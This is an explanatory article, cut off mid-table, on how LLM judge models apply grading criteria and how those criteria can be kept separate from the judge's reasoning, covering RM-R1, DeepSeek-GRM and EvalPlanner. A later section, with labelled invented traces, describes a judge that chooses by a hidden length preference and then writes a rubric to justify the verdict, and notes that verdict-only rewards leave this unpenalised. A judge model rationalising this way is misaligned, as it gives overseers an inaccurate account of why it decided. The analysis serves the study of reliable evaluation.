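# Separating a judge model's evaluation criteria from its reasoning

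## Judge models and the criteria they apply

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other systems, a practice researchers also call "LLM-as-a-judge". The model typically receives a task and one or more answers, writes some reasoning about them, and ends with a verdict: a score, a pass or fail, or the name of the better answer. The verdict is based on criteria, the standards that an answer has to meet, such as "states the dose limit" for an answer about a medicine. A person may write the criteria beforehand, the judge model may make them up while it reasons, or they may not be written down at all. Several groups of researchers have tried to separate the criteria from the reasoning that applies them, so that people can read the criteria, change them and give them to another judge without changing the reasoning.

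Judge models exist because ordinary programs can check only some kinds of work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that score other models' output, describes a simpler alternative, the rule-based checker, which runs unit tests on code or compares a maths answer with the known solution and returns a pass or fail. Such a checker needs a solution or a specification to check against. A legal opinion or an explanation of treatment options usually has no single right text, and human graders are expensive and inconsistent.

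### What a judge model receives and what it writes

A judge model's prompt usually contains the user's query, one or more candidate answers and the evaluation criteria, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on extracting the judging abilities of such models. The prompt may also contain a reference answer for comparison. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge (GPT-5.4-mini) receives the legal task, the reference solution and the answer to grade, always in that order and with no information about who or what wrote the answer. It then scores ten dimensions, including whether the result is correct, whether the answer identifies the legal issues, and how well the answer applies the rules to the facts.

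Those ten dimensions form a rubric, a written set of criteria. Many rubrics also give each criterion a weight. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, gives each question its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria in plain language. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and its weight. The raw reward is the sum of these scores, which the method then normalises so that rubrics with different totals are comparable. For example, a rubric for a question about a painkiller might give 5 points for stating the dose limit, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 2 for plain wording. An answer that states the limit in plain words but omits the alcohol warning would earn 7 of the 10 points.

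Some criteria describe errors to avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls these criteria pitfalls. It also says every item should be self-contained, so that a human or a model can assess it in isolation. An item such as "shows good clinical judgement" would not qualify, because the grader would have to supply most of the standard.

What the judge model writes before its verdict is its reasoning trace. In the template that *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses, the model first generates an explanation of how two answers compare and then a letter, A or B, in brackets. The letter looks like an all-or-nothing choice, but the method reads a degree of confidence from it. The reward for answer A is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the letter A at that point:

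$$R(x, y_A) = \log \pi(t_A \mid x_{\text{input}})$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about −0.69.

A judge model can also work from written criteria without producing a reasoning trace. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tested five judge models that output only a single letter, using three wordings of the criteria. The first told the judge to choose the better or correct response, the second was stricter and made any material error grounds for rejection, and the third told the judge to check factual support "internally" before choosing. Any checking done under the third wording left no written record.

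### Scores, comparisons and scalar reward models

A pointwise judge scores one answer on its own, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks a whole set. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well judges grade students' mathematics, describes pairwise judging as central to preference collection, in which people or models choose which of two answers they prefer. Pointwise scoring matters when a grade has to be meaningful without comparison to other answers, as in marking schoolwork against a rubric.

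Criteria have to specify more when a judge scores one answer at a time than when it compares two. In a comparison, a criterion that both answers meet equally well doesn't affect the result, and the judge can pick a winner even if both answers are poor. A pointwise judge has no second answer to compare against. If the criterion is "explains the derivation", the judge needs a way to decide how much explanation earns half marks.

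An older way to automate grading is the scalar reward model, which outputs a number and no text. Developers generally build one by taking a language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and putting in a layer that produces a single score. They then train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the preferred one. The usual training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

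$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, $y^+$ the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the network until the preferred answers in the data tend to score higher than the rejected ones, without anyone having to say why one answer is better. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

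A generative reward model, by contrast, is a judge model that writes out its assessment, and developers use its verdict to train another model. Liu and colleagues find that in some reasoning tasks, generative models typically outperform scalar ones built on the same base model. However, generative models are slower because they must write the assessment before giving a score.

### Where the verdicts go

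On a benchmark, the judge's verdicts determine the published score of the system being tested. Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, with the judge replacing a human grader. The model in training produces several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. Liu and colleagues add two other uses, which are picking the best of several answers when a model is in use and filtering machine-written examples before they go into a training set.

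A model can even be trained on its own verdicts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek had the model judge answers to open-ended questions repeatedly, then used the votes as feedback in its alignment training. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the answer it should, the model averaged 87.0 with single judgments and 89.6 with a majority vote of six.

The same judge model often scores answers during training and grades the finished model. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini judges eight sampled answers per prompt on every rubric criterion, and those judgments are the training reward. It then grades the trained system on 220 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. *Rubricon* (2026), which generates rubrics automatically, likewise uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both to score answers during training and to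 grade the finished models on held-out medical questions. The final grading uses criteria written by physicians, which protects the result against faults in the training rubric but not against faults in the judge. If Flash-Lite scored answers higher for some feature that no criterion mentions, training could push the model towards that feature and the final test could count the change as progress. *BenGER* takes more care, checking its judge against human graders and five other judge models.

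### Where the criteria reside

A judge model's criteria can be stored in its weights. These latent criteria shape the verdict, but no one has written them down. Scalar reward models are the plainest example. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used reward model, learned from 26 million preference pairs. Whatever standards those pairs had in common are now somewhere in its weights. Nearly the same thing can happen with a judge that works from a prompt. If the prompt asks only for the "better" response and doesn't define "better", the model applies a standard it learned in training.

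The criteria can also appear in the reasoning trace. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) includes the prompt for DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3. The prompt provides some general evaluation criteria and instructs the judge to add criteria specific to the query, weight them, analyse the answers step by step and give each an integer score from 1 to 10. For a question about a painkiller, such a judge might write that safety information counts for half the mark, and then grade on that basis. The judge therefore writes the specific criteria and their weights when it already has the answers, while the general criteria are fixed in the prompt.

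A judge model can choose its own criteria or receive them along with the answers it evaluates. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses both arrangements. The judge in training receives an instruction, two responses and the request "Propose your rubric and decide which response is better". A second copy of the judge, which acts as its teacher, receives the same instruction and responses with a rubric from experts, and must evaluate each criterion in turn before giving a verdict. Both copies produce text that mentions criteria, so a reader who saw only that text might not be able to tell which copy chose its own.

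Rubrics that come from outside the judge model can be written by human experts, by users or by other language models, as Liu and colleagues note. Some projects now build libraries of these rubrics for repeated use.

### The complaint

Xie and colleagues, who work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and Ant Group, criticise most earlier judges. They write that standard judge prompts leave the criteria latent. They consider more specialised judges easier to read, citing Prometheus, which was trained to give fine-grained feedback, and RM-R1, which writes its own rubric as part of its reasoning. But they say these judges also "lack mechanisms to explicitly decouple the criteria from the model's reasoning process".

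This criticism applies more to RM-R1 than to the Prometheus models. Liu and colleagues class the later Prometheus 2 among judges that use user-defined criteria, which already separates the criteria from the reasoning to some degree. But the criticism seems right for judges that write their own rubrics, and it has practical consequences.

A hospital might find that its judge model passes answers about painkillers that don't state a dose limit. If the criteria are in a separate rubric, a pharmacist can read it, see that it doesn't mention the limit, add a line and have the answers graded again. (If the rubric already has that line, the fault lies in how the judge applied it.) A scalar reward model has no written criteria to read, so the developers would have to collect new preference pairs in which the dose limit makes the difference, retrain the model, and hope that its other standards didn't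 change. A judge that writes criteria in its reasoning trace falls between the two. The pharmacist can see which criteria it listed for this answer, which helps diagnose the problem, but the next run will produce a new list. The obvious fix is to add "the answer must state the dose limit" to the prompt, which amounts to supplying the criterion from outside.

Rubrics are reused partly to save money. *Rubric-Grounded RL* has a strong, expensive model write the rubrics once, before training starts, and a cheaper judge apply them at every training step, so the expensive model isn't paid for each of the thousands of judgments. Reuse also makes comparisons fairer. *Rubricon* trained the same base model twice on 1,204 medical prompts, with the same recipe and the same judge, and changed only the source of the training rubrics. It then graded both resulting models on 500 other prompts against the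 physicians' criteria. The experiment requires training rubrics that can be replaced without changing anything else, and final criteria that are the same for both models. If the judge had made up new standards for every answer, the two models' scores would not have been directly comparable.

Developers still have reasons to let judges write their own criteria. Many tasks come without a stated standard, and Xie and colleagues concede that expert-written rubrics scale poorly. Criteria that a judge writes for a specific question can at least fit that question. An external rubric can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that if a generated rubric misses an important requirement, the reward may mislead even when the feedback that follows reads fluently. However, people can find such an omission when the rubric is a fixed text.

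Xie and colleagues propose learning a rubric from a small set of preference pairs and fixing it before judging starts. However, their sentence about earlier judges gives no way to tell a decoupled judge from a coupled one. A judge could count as decoupled if its rubric is kept in a separate file or, on a stricter reading, only if its verdict also follows that rubric.

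## What it means for criteria to be separate from reasoning

Researchers use "decoupled" for more than one arrangement. Xie and colleagues use it for a rubric that stays fixed once judging starts and is used for many judgments. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) use it for EvalPlanner, a judge model that writes a new evaluation plan for each judgment, carries it out and gives a verdict in a single output.

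"Separate" can mean at least five things. The division below is this reference's own, because the field has no standard one.

- Explicitness: the criteria exist as text that people can read and edit apart from the reasoning trace.
- Prior fixing: the criteria are final before the judge model sees the answers it will grade, and they don't change as it reasons.
- Control: the verdict changes when a criterion's meaning changes, and stays the same when only its wording does.
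- Exclusivity: nothing affects the verdict except the stated criteria and the features of the answers that they name.
- Portability: a different competent judge, given the same criteria, reaches the same verdict.

From here on, $x$ is the task, $y$ the answer or answers, $c$ the criteria, $z$ the reasoning trace and $v$ the verdict.

### Where the criteria come from

In the cleanest arrangement, the criteria come from the task alone. A person or a model, $G$, reads the task and writes criteria, and then a judge, $J$, reads everything:

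$$c \sim G(x), \qquad (z, v) \sim J(x, y, c)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the output can vary from run to run. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses this arrangement as a baseline. One model call reads only the user's prompt and writes four to seven questions that a grader can check independently, and a second call scores two answers against them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, build a whole system this way and point out that every answer to the same question is judged by the same criteria, since $c$ depends only on $x$. Their judge also reads one answer at a time, so an answer's score can't depend on the other answers or their order.

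Other systems generate the criteria from both the task and the answers, $c \sim G(x, y)$. *CriticGen* (2026) writes a new rubric for each question-answer pair, with a scale from 0 to 5 for each dimension, and ties the criteria to the ways that answer might fail. This makes the feedback more specific, but the judge may apply different standards to two answers to the same question.

The criteria can also be part of the reasoning trace, as in DeepSeek-GRM. The judge then receives only $x$ and $y$, and $c$ is a passage somewhere in $z$. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* describes this as a deliberate choice to treat the judge's principles as part of generating the reward rather than as a preprocessing step. EvalPlanner is harder to classify. In Saha and colleagues' equation, the plan depends on $x$ alone, and the model that wrote the first plans for the training data was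 given only the instruction. However, the trained judge has both answers in its input when it writes the plan. It may have learned to ignore them when planning, but nothing in the setup prevents them from affecting the plan.

Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller and neither of two replies mentions the maximum dose. A model that looks for differences between the replies has no basis for a criterion about the dose limit. Liu and Wang warn that criteria drawn from observed answers can overlook requirements that all the candidates meet or all of them miss. They add that a generator trained on such criteria may keep this bias even when it later writes criteria from the task alone. So $c \sim G(x)$ describes what the generator reads when it is in use, but answers used to produce its training criteria may still influence what it writes.

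### Dependence in one direction

Separate criteria are not independent of the reasoning. If the reasoning didn't depend on the criteria at all, the judge would be ignoring its rubric. What separation requires is dependence in one direction: the criteria shape the reasoning, and neither the reasoning nor the answers reshape the criteria. In probabilities,

$$p(c, z, v \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y, c)\; p(v \mid x, y, c, z)$$

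The rules of probability allow the same expansion for any judge, with $p(c \mid x, y)$ as the first term. This equation adds only the assumption that the first term does not depend on $y$. It also holds for a judge that never uses its rubric, because $c$ can appear in the last two terms without affecting them. The equation therefore expresses prior fixing but not control, which has to be stated separately.

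Saha and colleagues seem to want both. They say they split the plan from its execution partly because doing so "tries to enforce" that the reasoning follows the plan.

### One example under the five conditions

A patient asks how often to take a painkiller. Reply A is curt: "One every six hours, four a day at most." Reply B is sympathetic and explains that the tablets work best with food, but it doesn't give a dose limit. The criterion $c$ is "prefer the reply that states the dose limit", so the verdict should be A.

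A judge meets the explicitness condition if this criterion is in a file that the hospital's pharmacist can open and change. A scalar reward model doesn't meet the condition, even if it scores A higher. Neither does a judge that writes "dose limits matter most" only in its reasoning trace.

One can test prior fixing by replacing A and B with two other replies and checking whether $c$ stays the same. It does when the judge's rubric comes from a call given only the patient's question, but not when the judge reads B first and writes a rubric that gives reassurance the most weight because B is kind. Saving that second rubric to a file would make it explicit, but it would still be tailored to B. A judge can also start with the pharmacist's criterion and drop it halfway through the trace, for example by deciding that the limit is on the packet anyway and tone should decide. The test isn't available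 for latent criteria. When a scalar model appears to score two replies by different standards, an observer can't tell whether the standard changed or one complicated standard applied to both.

Control concerns what happens to the verdict when someone changes the criterion and leaves the replies alone. Let $\bar{c}$ be a criterion that should reverse the verdict, such as "prefer the reply that leaves out the dose limit", and let $c'$ be a paraphrase of $c$, such as "choose the answer that tells the patient the maximum". Then control requires

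$$v(x, y, \bar{c}) \neq v(x, y, c) \quad \text{and} \quad v(x, y, c') = v(x, y, c)$$

For a judge whose output varies between runs, these conditions apply to how often it gives each verdict. A judge with control picks A under the original criterion, B under the reversed criterion, and A under the paraphrase. A judge that picks B every time because it is the warmer reply is explicit without control, since the pharmacist's criterion is in its prompt word for word but does not determine its verdict. A judge that picks A every time also lacks control, but this is harder to notice because A is the verdict the pharmacist wanted.

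In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) add a companion test that keeps the criterion the same but replaces an answer that satisfies it with one that violates it. They expect the verdict to flip in both tests, but the small judge model they tried often didn't change its verdict. The second test helps because a judge could react to a word like "leaves out" in the criterion without checking the replies. Deleting "four a day at most" from A would expose that.

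Exclusivity concerns everything that the criterion does not name. Take a feature $f$ of the answers, such as warmth, and change it to $f'$ while leaving the dose information alone:

$$v(x, y_{f \to f'}, c) = v(x, y, c) \quad \text{for every feature } f \text{ that } c \text{ does not name}$$

The condition also covers influences outside the answers' text, such as their order or the name of the model that wrote them. In this example, a judge meets the condition if it gives reply A the same score after someone rewrites the reply in a friendly tone but keeps the same limit.

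A judge can have control but fail exclusivity. Suppose that under $c$ a judge gives 3 points for stating the limit and 1 point for warmth. Reply A is curt but states the limit, so it scores 3 and beats reply B, which is warm but omits the limit and scores 1. Under the reversed criterion, the judge subtracts 3 points for stating the limit, so A scores −3, B still scores 1, and B wins. The judge has followed the criterion both times. But under $c$ a warm version of A would score 4, gaining a point for a quality the criterion doesn't mention. A test that checked only which reply won would miss this, because A beats B under $c$ in either tone. If the scores were rewards in training, the extra point would still teach the model to be warm.

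If warmth were worth 5 points, B would win under both criteria, by 5 to 3 and then by 5 to −3, so control would fail too. The two conditions can therefore fail for the same reason, and whether a criterion swap reveals the unwanted influence depends on how large that influence is compared with the criterion.

Testing for exclusivity means editing answers one feature at a time, which is hard to do cleanly because, for example, a friendlier reply is usually longer. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) compares a generated rubric with an expert one by editing responses to satisfy or violate one of the two, rather than scoring whatever responses are available. Testing for exclusivity would instead require edits that don't change how well the response meets any item in the rubric.

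A judge meets the portability condition if the pharmacist can give the same criterion to another company's model and still get A. It fails if the second model reads "dose limit" as a maximum in milligrams. Reply A gives a number of tablets, so neither reply would then meet the criterion, and the second judge might pick B for its tone. *ExecRubrics* (2026) says the semantics of each written criterion "are still mediated by" the judge model. The pharmacist could prevent this misreading by writing "the maximum number of tablets in a day".

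Judges can interpret a criterion the same way and still disagree. Liu and Wang describe two judge models with practically the same rule, that the response must contain the letter p at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other 13. Their own judge counted with a short program and preferred the first response in all six runs. The other judge only read the responses and preferred the second every time. The definition of portability includes the word "competent" to exclude cases like this, although it may be hard to tell in advance which judges are competent for which criteria. Agreement between judges can also mislead, since two models that both favour warm replies will agree on B whatever the rubric contains.

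### Accuracy, faithful reasoning and agreement with people

Developers mostly evaluate judge models by accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a reference label, but a judge can be accurate while using the wrong standard. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred response B for four reasons, including that response A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini and the larger o3 also preferred B, so both were scored as correct. But o3 gave three of the experts' reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead cited B's emoji and its heading, which claimed the ads were under 100 characters.

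*Judging the Justification* (2026) reports a similar pair of judgments. Both preferred the correct response, but one accepted a false calculation in the rejected response and based its preference largely on presentation. The paper's method scores separately whether the reasons favour the verdict, whether they are sound, and whether they cover the decisive point. The two judgments scored almost the same on the first measure and differed sharply on the other two. In both papers, though, the evidence is what the judges wrote. A model that cites emoji may have chosen for some other reason, so these examples show that correct verdicts can come with bad stated reasons, but not that those reasons produced the verdicts.

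The reverse also happens. If the hospital's rubric rewards only a sympathetic tone, a judge that meets all five conditions will pick reply B, and the patient won't learn the limit. *RubricBench* (2026) isolates the effect of the criteria by running the same judge with its own rubrics and then with human-written ones, keeping everything else the same. It finds that the self-written rubrics persistently do worse. Accuracy can also rise while the criteria get worse by another measure. Liu and Wang trained their rubric generator further, rewarding it for rubrics that led to the preferred verdict. On one set of instruction-following prompts, accuracy then rose from 61.0% to 62.1%, while the overlap between the generator's criteria and expert-written ones fell from 46.3 to 38.1 out of 100.

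Faithfulness is a property of the reasoning trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses an established definition of faithfulness, the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Suppose a judge reads replies A and B, then decides that dose limits should count most, writes that down and picks A. Its trace may be perfectly faithful, because it reports the standard the judge used. But the standard was not fixed before the judge read the replies, and it might have been different if the judge had read other replies.

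Separation doesn't require a faithful trace either, or any trace at all. The judges in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that output a single letter could in principle pass every criterion swap. When there is a trace, the criteria can affect the verdict through it or directly. Zaman and Srivastava measure these two routes for hints added to a prompt, first changing the hint while holding the trace fixed, then changing the trace while holding the prompt fixed. Control concerns the combined effect of both routes, so a judge could follow its rubric reliably and still write a trace that explains little about how it did so. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a trace that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. For a pharmacist checking whether warmth affected the score, an incomplete trace would be nearly as unhelpful as a false one.

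Agreement with people is also a poor substitute for separation. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked judge models whether medical replies left out information that patients need, and compared their answers with clinicians' assessments. In one case, the clinician and the model both judged a reply incomplete, but for different reasons. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, and the model's was that it lacked advice about when to seek help and about conditions such as preeclampsia. The reasons fully matched for only 24.6% of the replies that both judged incomplete. A judge could also follow its criteria exactly and still disagree with people, for instance if most patients preferred the kind reply to the curt one. That would be a reason to reconsider the criterion, though the pharmacist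 might well decide to keep it.

### Revising criteria after seeing answers

One objection to fixing criteria in advance is that good judges learn from cases. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) report that the nine practitioners they studied changed their criteria as they graded, which they call criteria drift. They conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people have judged some outputs. They doubt that more time would end the drift, and compare grading with courts of law, where standards keep developing as new cases come in. If they are right, a rubric that nobody may change after seeing an answer will be a bad one.

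The objection is right about rubrics over their lifetime, but prior fixing applies to a single judgment. Suppose the pharmacist reviews fifty graded replies and finds one that states the adult limit to the parent of a small child. She changes the criterion to "states the dose limit for the patient's age" and has all fifty graded again. If $c_t$ is the rubric in round $t$, with answers $y_t$ and verdicts $v_t$, then

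$$c_{t+1} = \text{revise}(c_t, y_t, v_t)$$

and $c_t$ stays constant until round $t$ is over. Shankar and colleagues recommend something similar when they compare their participants with teachers, who adjust a rubric as they see more work and then regrade. Revision within a judgment is different. A judge that lowers the weight of the dose limit while comparing A and B, because B is so reassuring, has changed the standard for one patient's replies and left no new rubric for anyone to approve or apply to the rest.

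The distinction doesn't entirely remove the problem, because when the pharmacist regrades the same fifty replies, the new criterion comes partly from those replies. It is fully fixed in advance only for answers that arrive later. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of the drift in its participants' criteria was genuine and how much was a response to the particular outputs they saw. Testing the revised rubric on new replies would help distinguish the two, since a criterion that suited only the first fifty should be of little use on the next fifty.

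Keeping the criteria fixed during a judgment also has a drawback. If reply A stated a limit twice the safe one, it would still state a limit, so a judge bound by the criterion would have to prefer it. The judge could return A with a warning that the criterion seems wrong for this case, which would give the pharmacist what she needs to revise it. But the bad verdict would stand until then, and in training it would already have been used as a reward.

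## Criteria written inside the judge's own reasoning

When nobody has written criteria for a task, a judge model can write its own before giving its verdict in the same output. RM-R1, DeepSeek-GRM and EvalPlanner all work this way. The criteria are called rubrics in RM-R1, principles in DeepSeek-GRM and plans in EvalPlanner. In all three, the model already has the answers in its prompt when it writes the criteria.

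### RM-R1

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of judge models that compare two answers. The prompt tells the model to first classify the task as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, code and questions that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended conversation, changes of style and safety questions.

For a chat task, the model writes a rubric for the question, gives each item a weight and justifies its choices. It then compares the answers against the rubric, quoting or summarising them, and ends by choosing A or B. For a reasoning task, the model solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric, then checks both answers against its solution for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. The prompt therefore fixes the criteria for reasoning tasks, and the model adds something closer to a reference answer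 than to a rubric.

The model generates its judgment $j$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$r_\theta(j \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(j_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j_{<t})$$

The rubric is an early part of $j$, so each of its tokens depends on both answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$, as well as on the question $x$. The prompt calls for criteria tailored to the question, but both answers are in the model's context when it writes the criteria.

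The first stage of training is distillation, in which a model learns to imitate text from stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments for just under 9,000 examples, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat tasks. Chen and colleagues gave those failures to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct verdicts, and o3 wrote new traces that ended with those verdicts. The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 examples, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of the rubric's quality.

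Chen and colleagues also measured how much each part of the design adds, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench. The original model scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning with a prompt that asked for a comparison but no rubric raised this to 89.5. Asking for a rubric raised it to 90.1, sorting the tasks raised it to 90.8, and distillation raised it to 91.4. The rubric step added 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning without it. On the harder chat questions it added one point, which is about five of the 456 items, so some of the gain could be noise.

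### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM splits its judgment into principles, which are its criteria, and a critique that applies them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* writes the two steps as

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m \sim p_\theta(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^n), \qquad C \sim r_\theta(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^n, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^m)$$

where the $p_i$ are the principles and $C$ is the critique, from which a program extracts the scores. A single model performs both steps, and the paper presents adapting the principles to the answers as an advantage.

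A preliminary experiment suggested that the quality of the principles matters. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles and 75.9 with principles it wrote itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to scores agreeing with the correct label, GPT-4o's score rose to 77.8. The smaller Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0 under the same three conditions. Because the filter used the correct labels, part of the improvement may come from the selection and not from better principles.

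To train DeepSeek-GRM, the researchers sampled judgments from existing models and discarded those with wrong scores, along with questions that the model always got right. For some samples, they put the correct answer in the prompt, which they call hinted sampling. The critiques in these hinted judgments sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, again using a reward of 1 or −1. When there were several answers, the reward was 1 if the model gave the best one the highest score.

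Without principle generation, the model's average over four benchmark scores fell from 69.9 to 67.5, a larger effect than the rubric step had in RM-R1.

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same answers many times, writing new principles each time, and add up the scores. With 32 samples the average reached 71.0, and using a second model to filter out weak judgments raised it to 72.8. But judging repeatedly makes the criteria harder to correct. If the total favoured a reply without a dose limit, the hospital's pharmacist would have up to 32 sets of principles to read and no single rubric to edit.

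### EvalPlanner

EvalPlanner comes closest to keeping its criteria apart from the answers. In one example from Saha and colleagues, a user asks for only the name and type of a restaurant described in a short text. Reply A adds the location and price range, while reply B gives just the two items. The judge's plan is to check for the requested items, check their values and look for anything extra. The plan also includes a reference answer that gives the type as "French pub". The judge then faults both replies for omitting "French" and picks B because A includes extra information. The check for extra information follows from the user's request, but it also matches the main difference between the replies, so the example doesn't show whether the plan was based on the request alone or shaped by the answers.

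For the first round of training data, a model wrote five plans from each instruction alone and carried out each plan eight times, four with the answers in each order. A trace counted as correct if its verdict was correct. For the second round, Saha and colleagues sampled complete traces, including the plans, from the partly trained judge. This round used about 17,000 of the 22,000 training examples, so for most of the data the plans came from a model that had already read the answers.

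The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred text more likely relative to rejected text. In the paper's formula, the two traces in a pair share the same plan $z$ and differ in the execution $e$ and verdict $y$. With $a$ and $b$ as the two answers, the log-probability of a trace is

$$\log p(z, e, y \mid x, a, b) = \log p(z \mid x, a, b) + \log p(e, y \mid x, a, b, z)$$

The method compares the two traces by subtraction, so the first term cancels. Under this formula, training gives no direct signal about which plans are better, and it can't penalise a plan for favouring one answer. According to the accompanying text, the traces differ in both plan and execution, so the actual pairs may have been more varied than the formula implies. An earlier training stage also taught the model to imitate whole traces that had reached correct verdicts, including their plans.

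### Preferences that come before the criteria

RM-R1 puts its rubric between labelled tags, and EvalPlanner marks where its plan begins and ends, so a program can extract the criteria. The criteria are explicit but not fixed in advance, because the model processes the whole prompt, including the answers, before it generates them. By then its internal state may already favour one answer, and the criteria may follow from that preference.

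Suppose that a judge has a latent preference for short replies. This is an invented trace for the painkiller question, where reply A is short and states the dose limit:

> My rubric is 60% safety information and 40% clarity. Safety counts more because an overdose can cause serious harm. Reply A states the maximum daily dose. Reply B is kind but doesn't state it. My verdict is Reply A.

The verdict is right and the reasons are good. Now suppose that the same judge compares two replies about cough syrup, and this time the longer one, B, states the limit. Its trace, also invented, might read:

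> My rubric weights directness at 60% and clarity at 40%, because a patient who feels ill needs a quick answer. Reply A answers in one line, while Reply B surrounds the answer with detail. My verdict is A.

Each trace is coherent when read alone, but comparing them shows that the main criterion changed in a way that favored the shorter reply both times.

A reward that depends only on the verdict doesn't penalise this habit as long as the preference leads to correct verdicts. If $q$ is the probability of a correct verdict, the expected reward is

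$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)\cdot(-1) = 2q - 1$$

A judge that applies a sound rubric and is right 90% of the time receives an average reward of 0.8. A judge that picks by length and writes a suitable rubric afterwards receives the same average reward if it is right equally often. RM-R1's training samples seven judgments per question and compares each reward with the group's average. If six are right, all six receive the same credit, which applies to both the rubric and the verdict. The judge in the invented example would lose reward on the cough syrup question because its verdict was wrong, not because of how it chose its criteria.

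Training data can contain shortcuts of this kind. Chen and colleagues found that in one part of a public preference dataset, making up about 30% of the data, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that the preferred answers lacked. They removed this part. If they had kept it, a judge could have earned the full reward on those examples by spotting the marker, whatever its rubric contained.

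A related concern is that when o3 rewrote the failed traces for the distillation data, it had the required verdict before it wrote the criteria. RM-R1 then learned to imitate the roughly 2,000 rewritten traces. A model can write a fair rubric even after seeing the answer, but the shortcuts in DeepSeek's hinted judgments show that seeing the answer can make the reasoning worse.

Chen and colleagues say that RM-R1 faithfully follows its own rubrics, citing a case study on the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%, and it favoured reply B on all four. A version trained without distillation put relevance first and chose reply A. Both rubrics included clarity and organisation, but one judge rated A's plain list clearer, while the other rated B clearer because it explained each symptom. The traces don't show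 whether the judges interpreted "clarity" differently or whether each used the criterion to support a choice it had already made.

So far, this argument shows only that rewarding a judge solely for its verdict allows it to choose criteria that fit a preference. Experiments are needed to test whether trained judges do this, but it is plausible because there is evidence that models' stated reasons omit real influences.

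### The case for self-written criteria

The main argument for letting a judge write its own criteria is that different tasks need different standards. Saha and colleagues argue that predefined evaluation prompts reduce accuracy and that people can't realistically rewrite them for every new kind of task. For example, EvalPlanner's plan for a coding problem lists test inputs with their expected outputs, while its plan for judging a response to a request for a discriminatory joke includes checking whether the response is respectful.

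A separate model could also adapt the criteria to the task, but a judge that writes its criteria after reading the answers can account for errors that nobody anticipated. For example, if a reply told a patient to take a painkiller with wine, the judge could add a criterion about alcohol that a rubric about dose limits would lack.

Judges also tend to be more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1's base model on the full dataset to output only the verdict, and it averaged 77.4 on three benchmarks. RM-R1, which reasons first, averaged 81.2.

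Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, made a more direct comparison with three small Qwen 3 models, which can run with or without a "thinking" mode that writes reasoning before the verdict. They tested every RewardBench pair with the answers in both orders. They also tried to improve the non-thinking judges by adding worked examples or a rubric written for each part of the benchmark. The results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, were as follows (accuracy in per cent, and computation relative to the plain judge, averaged over the four categories):

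| Judge | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.00 |
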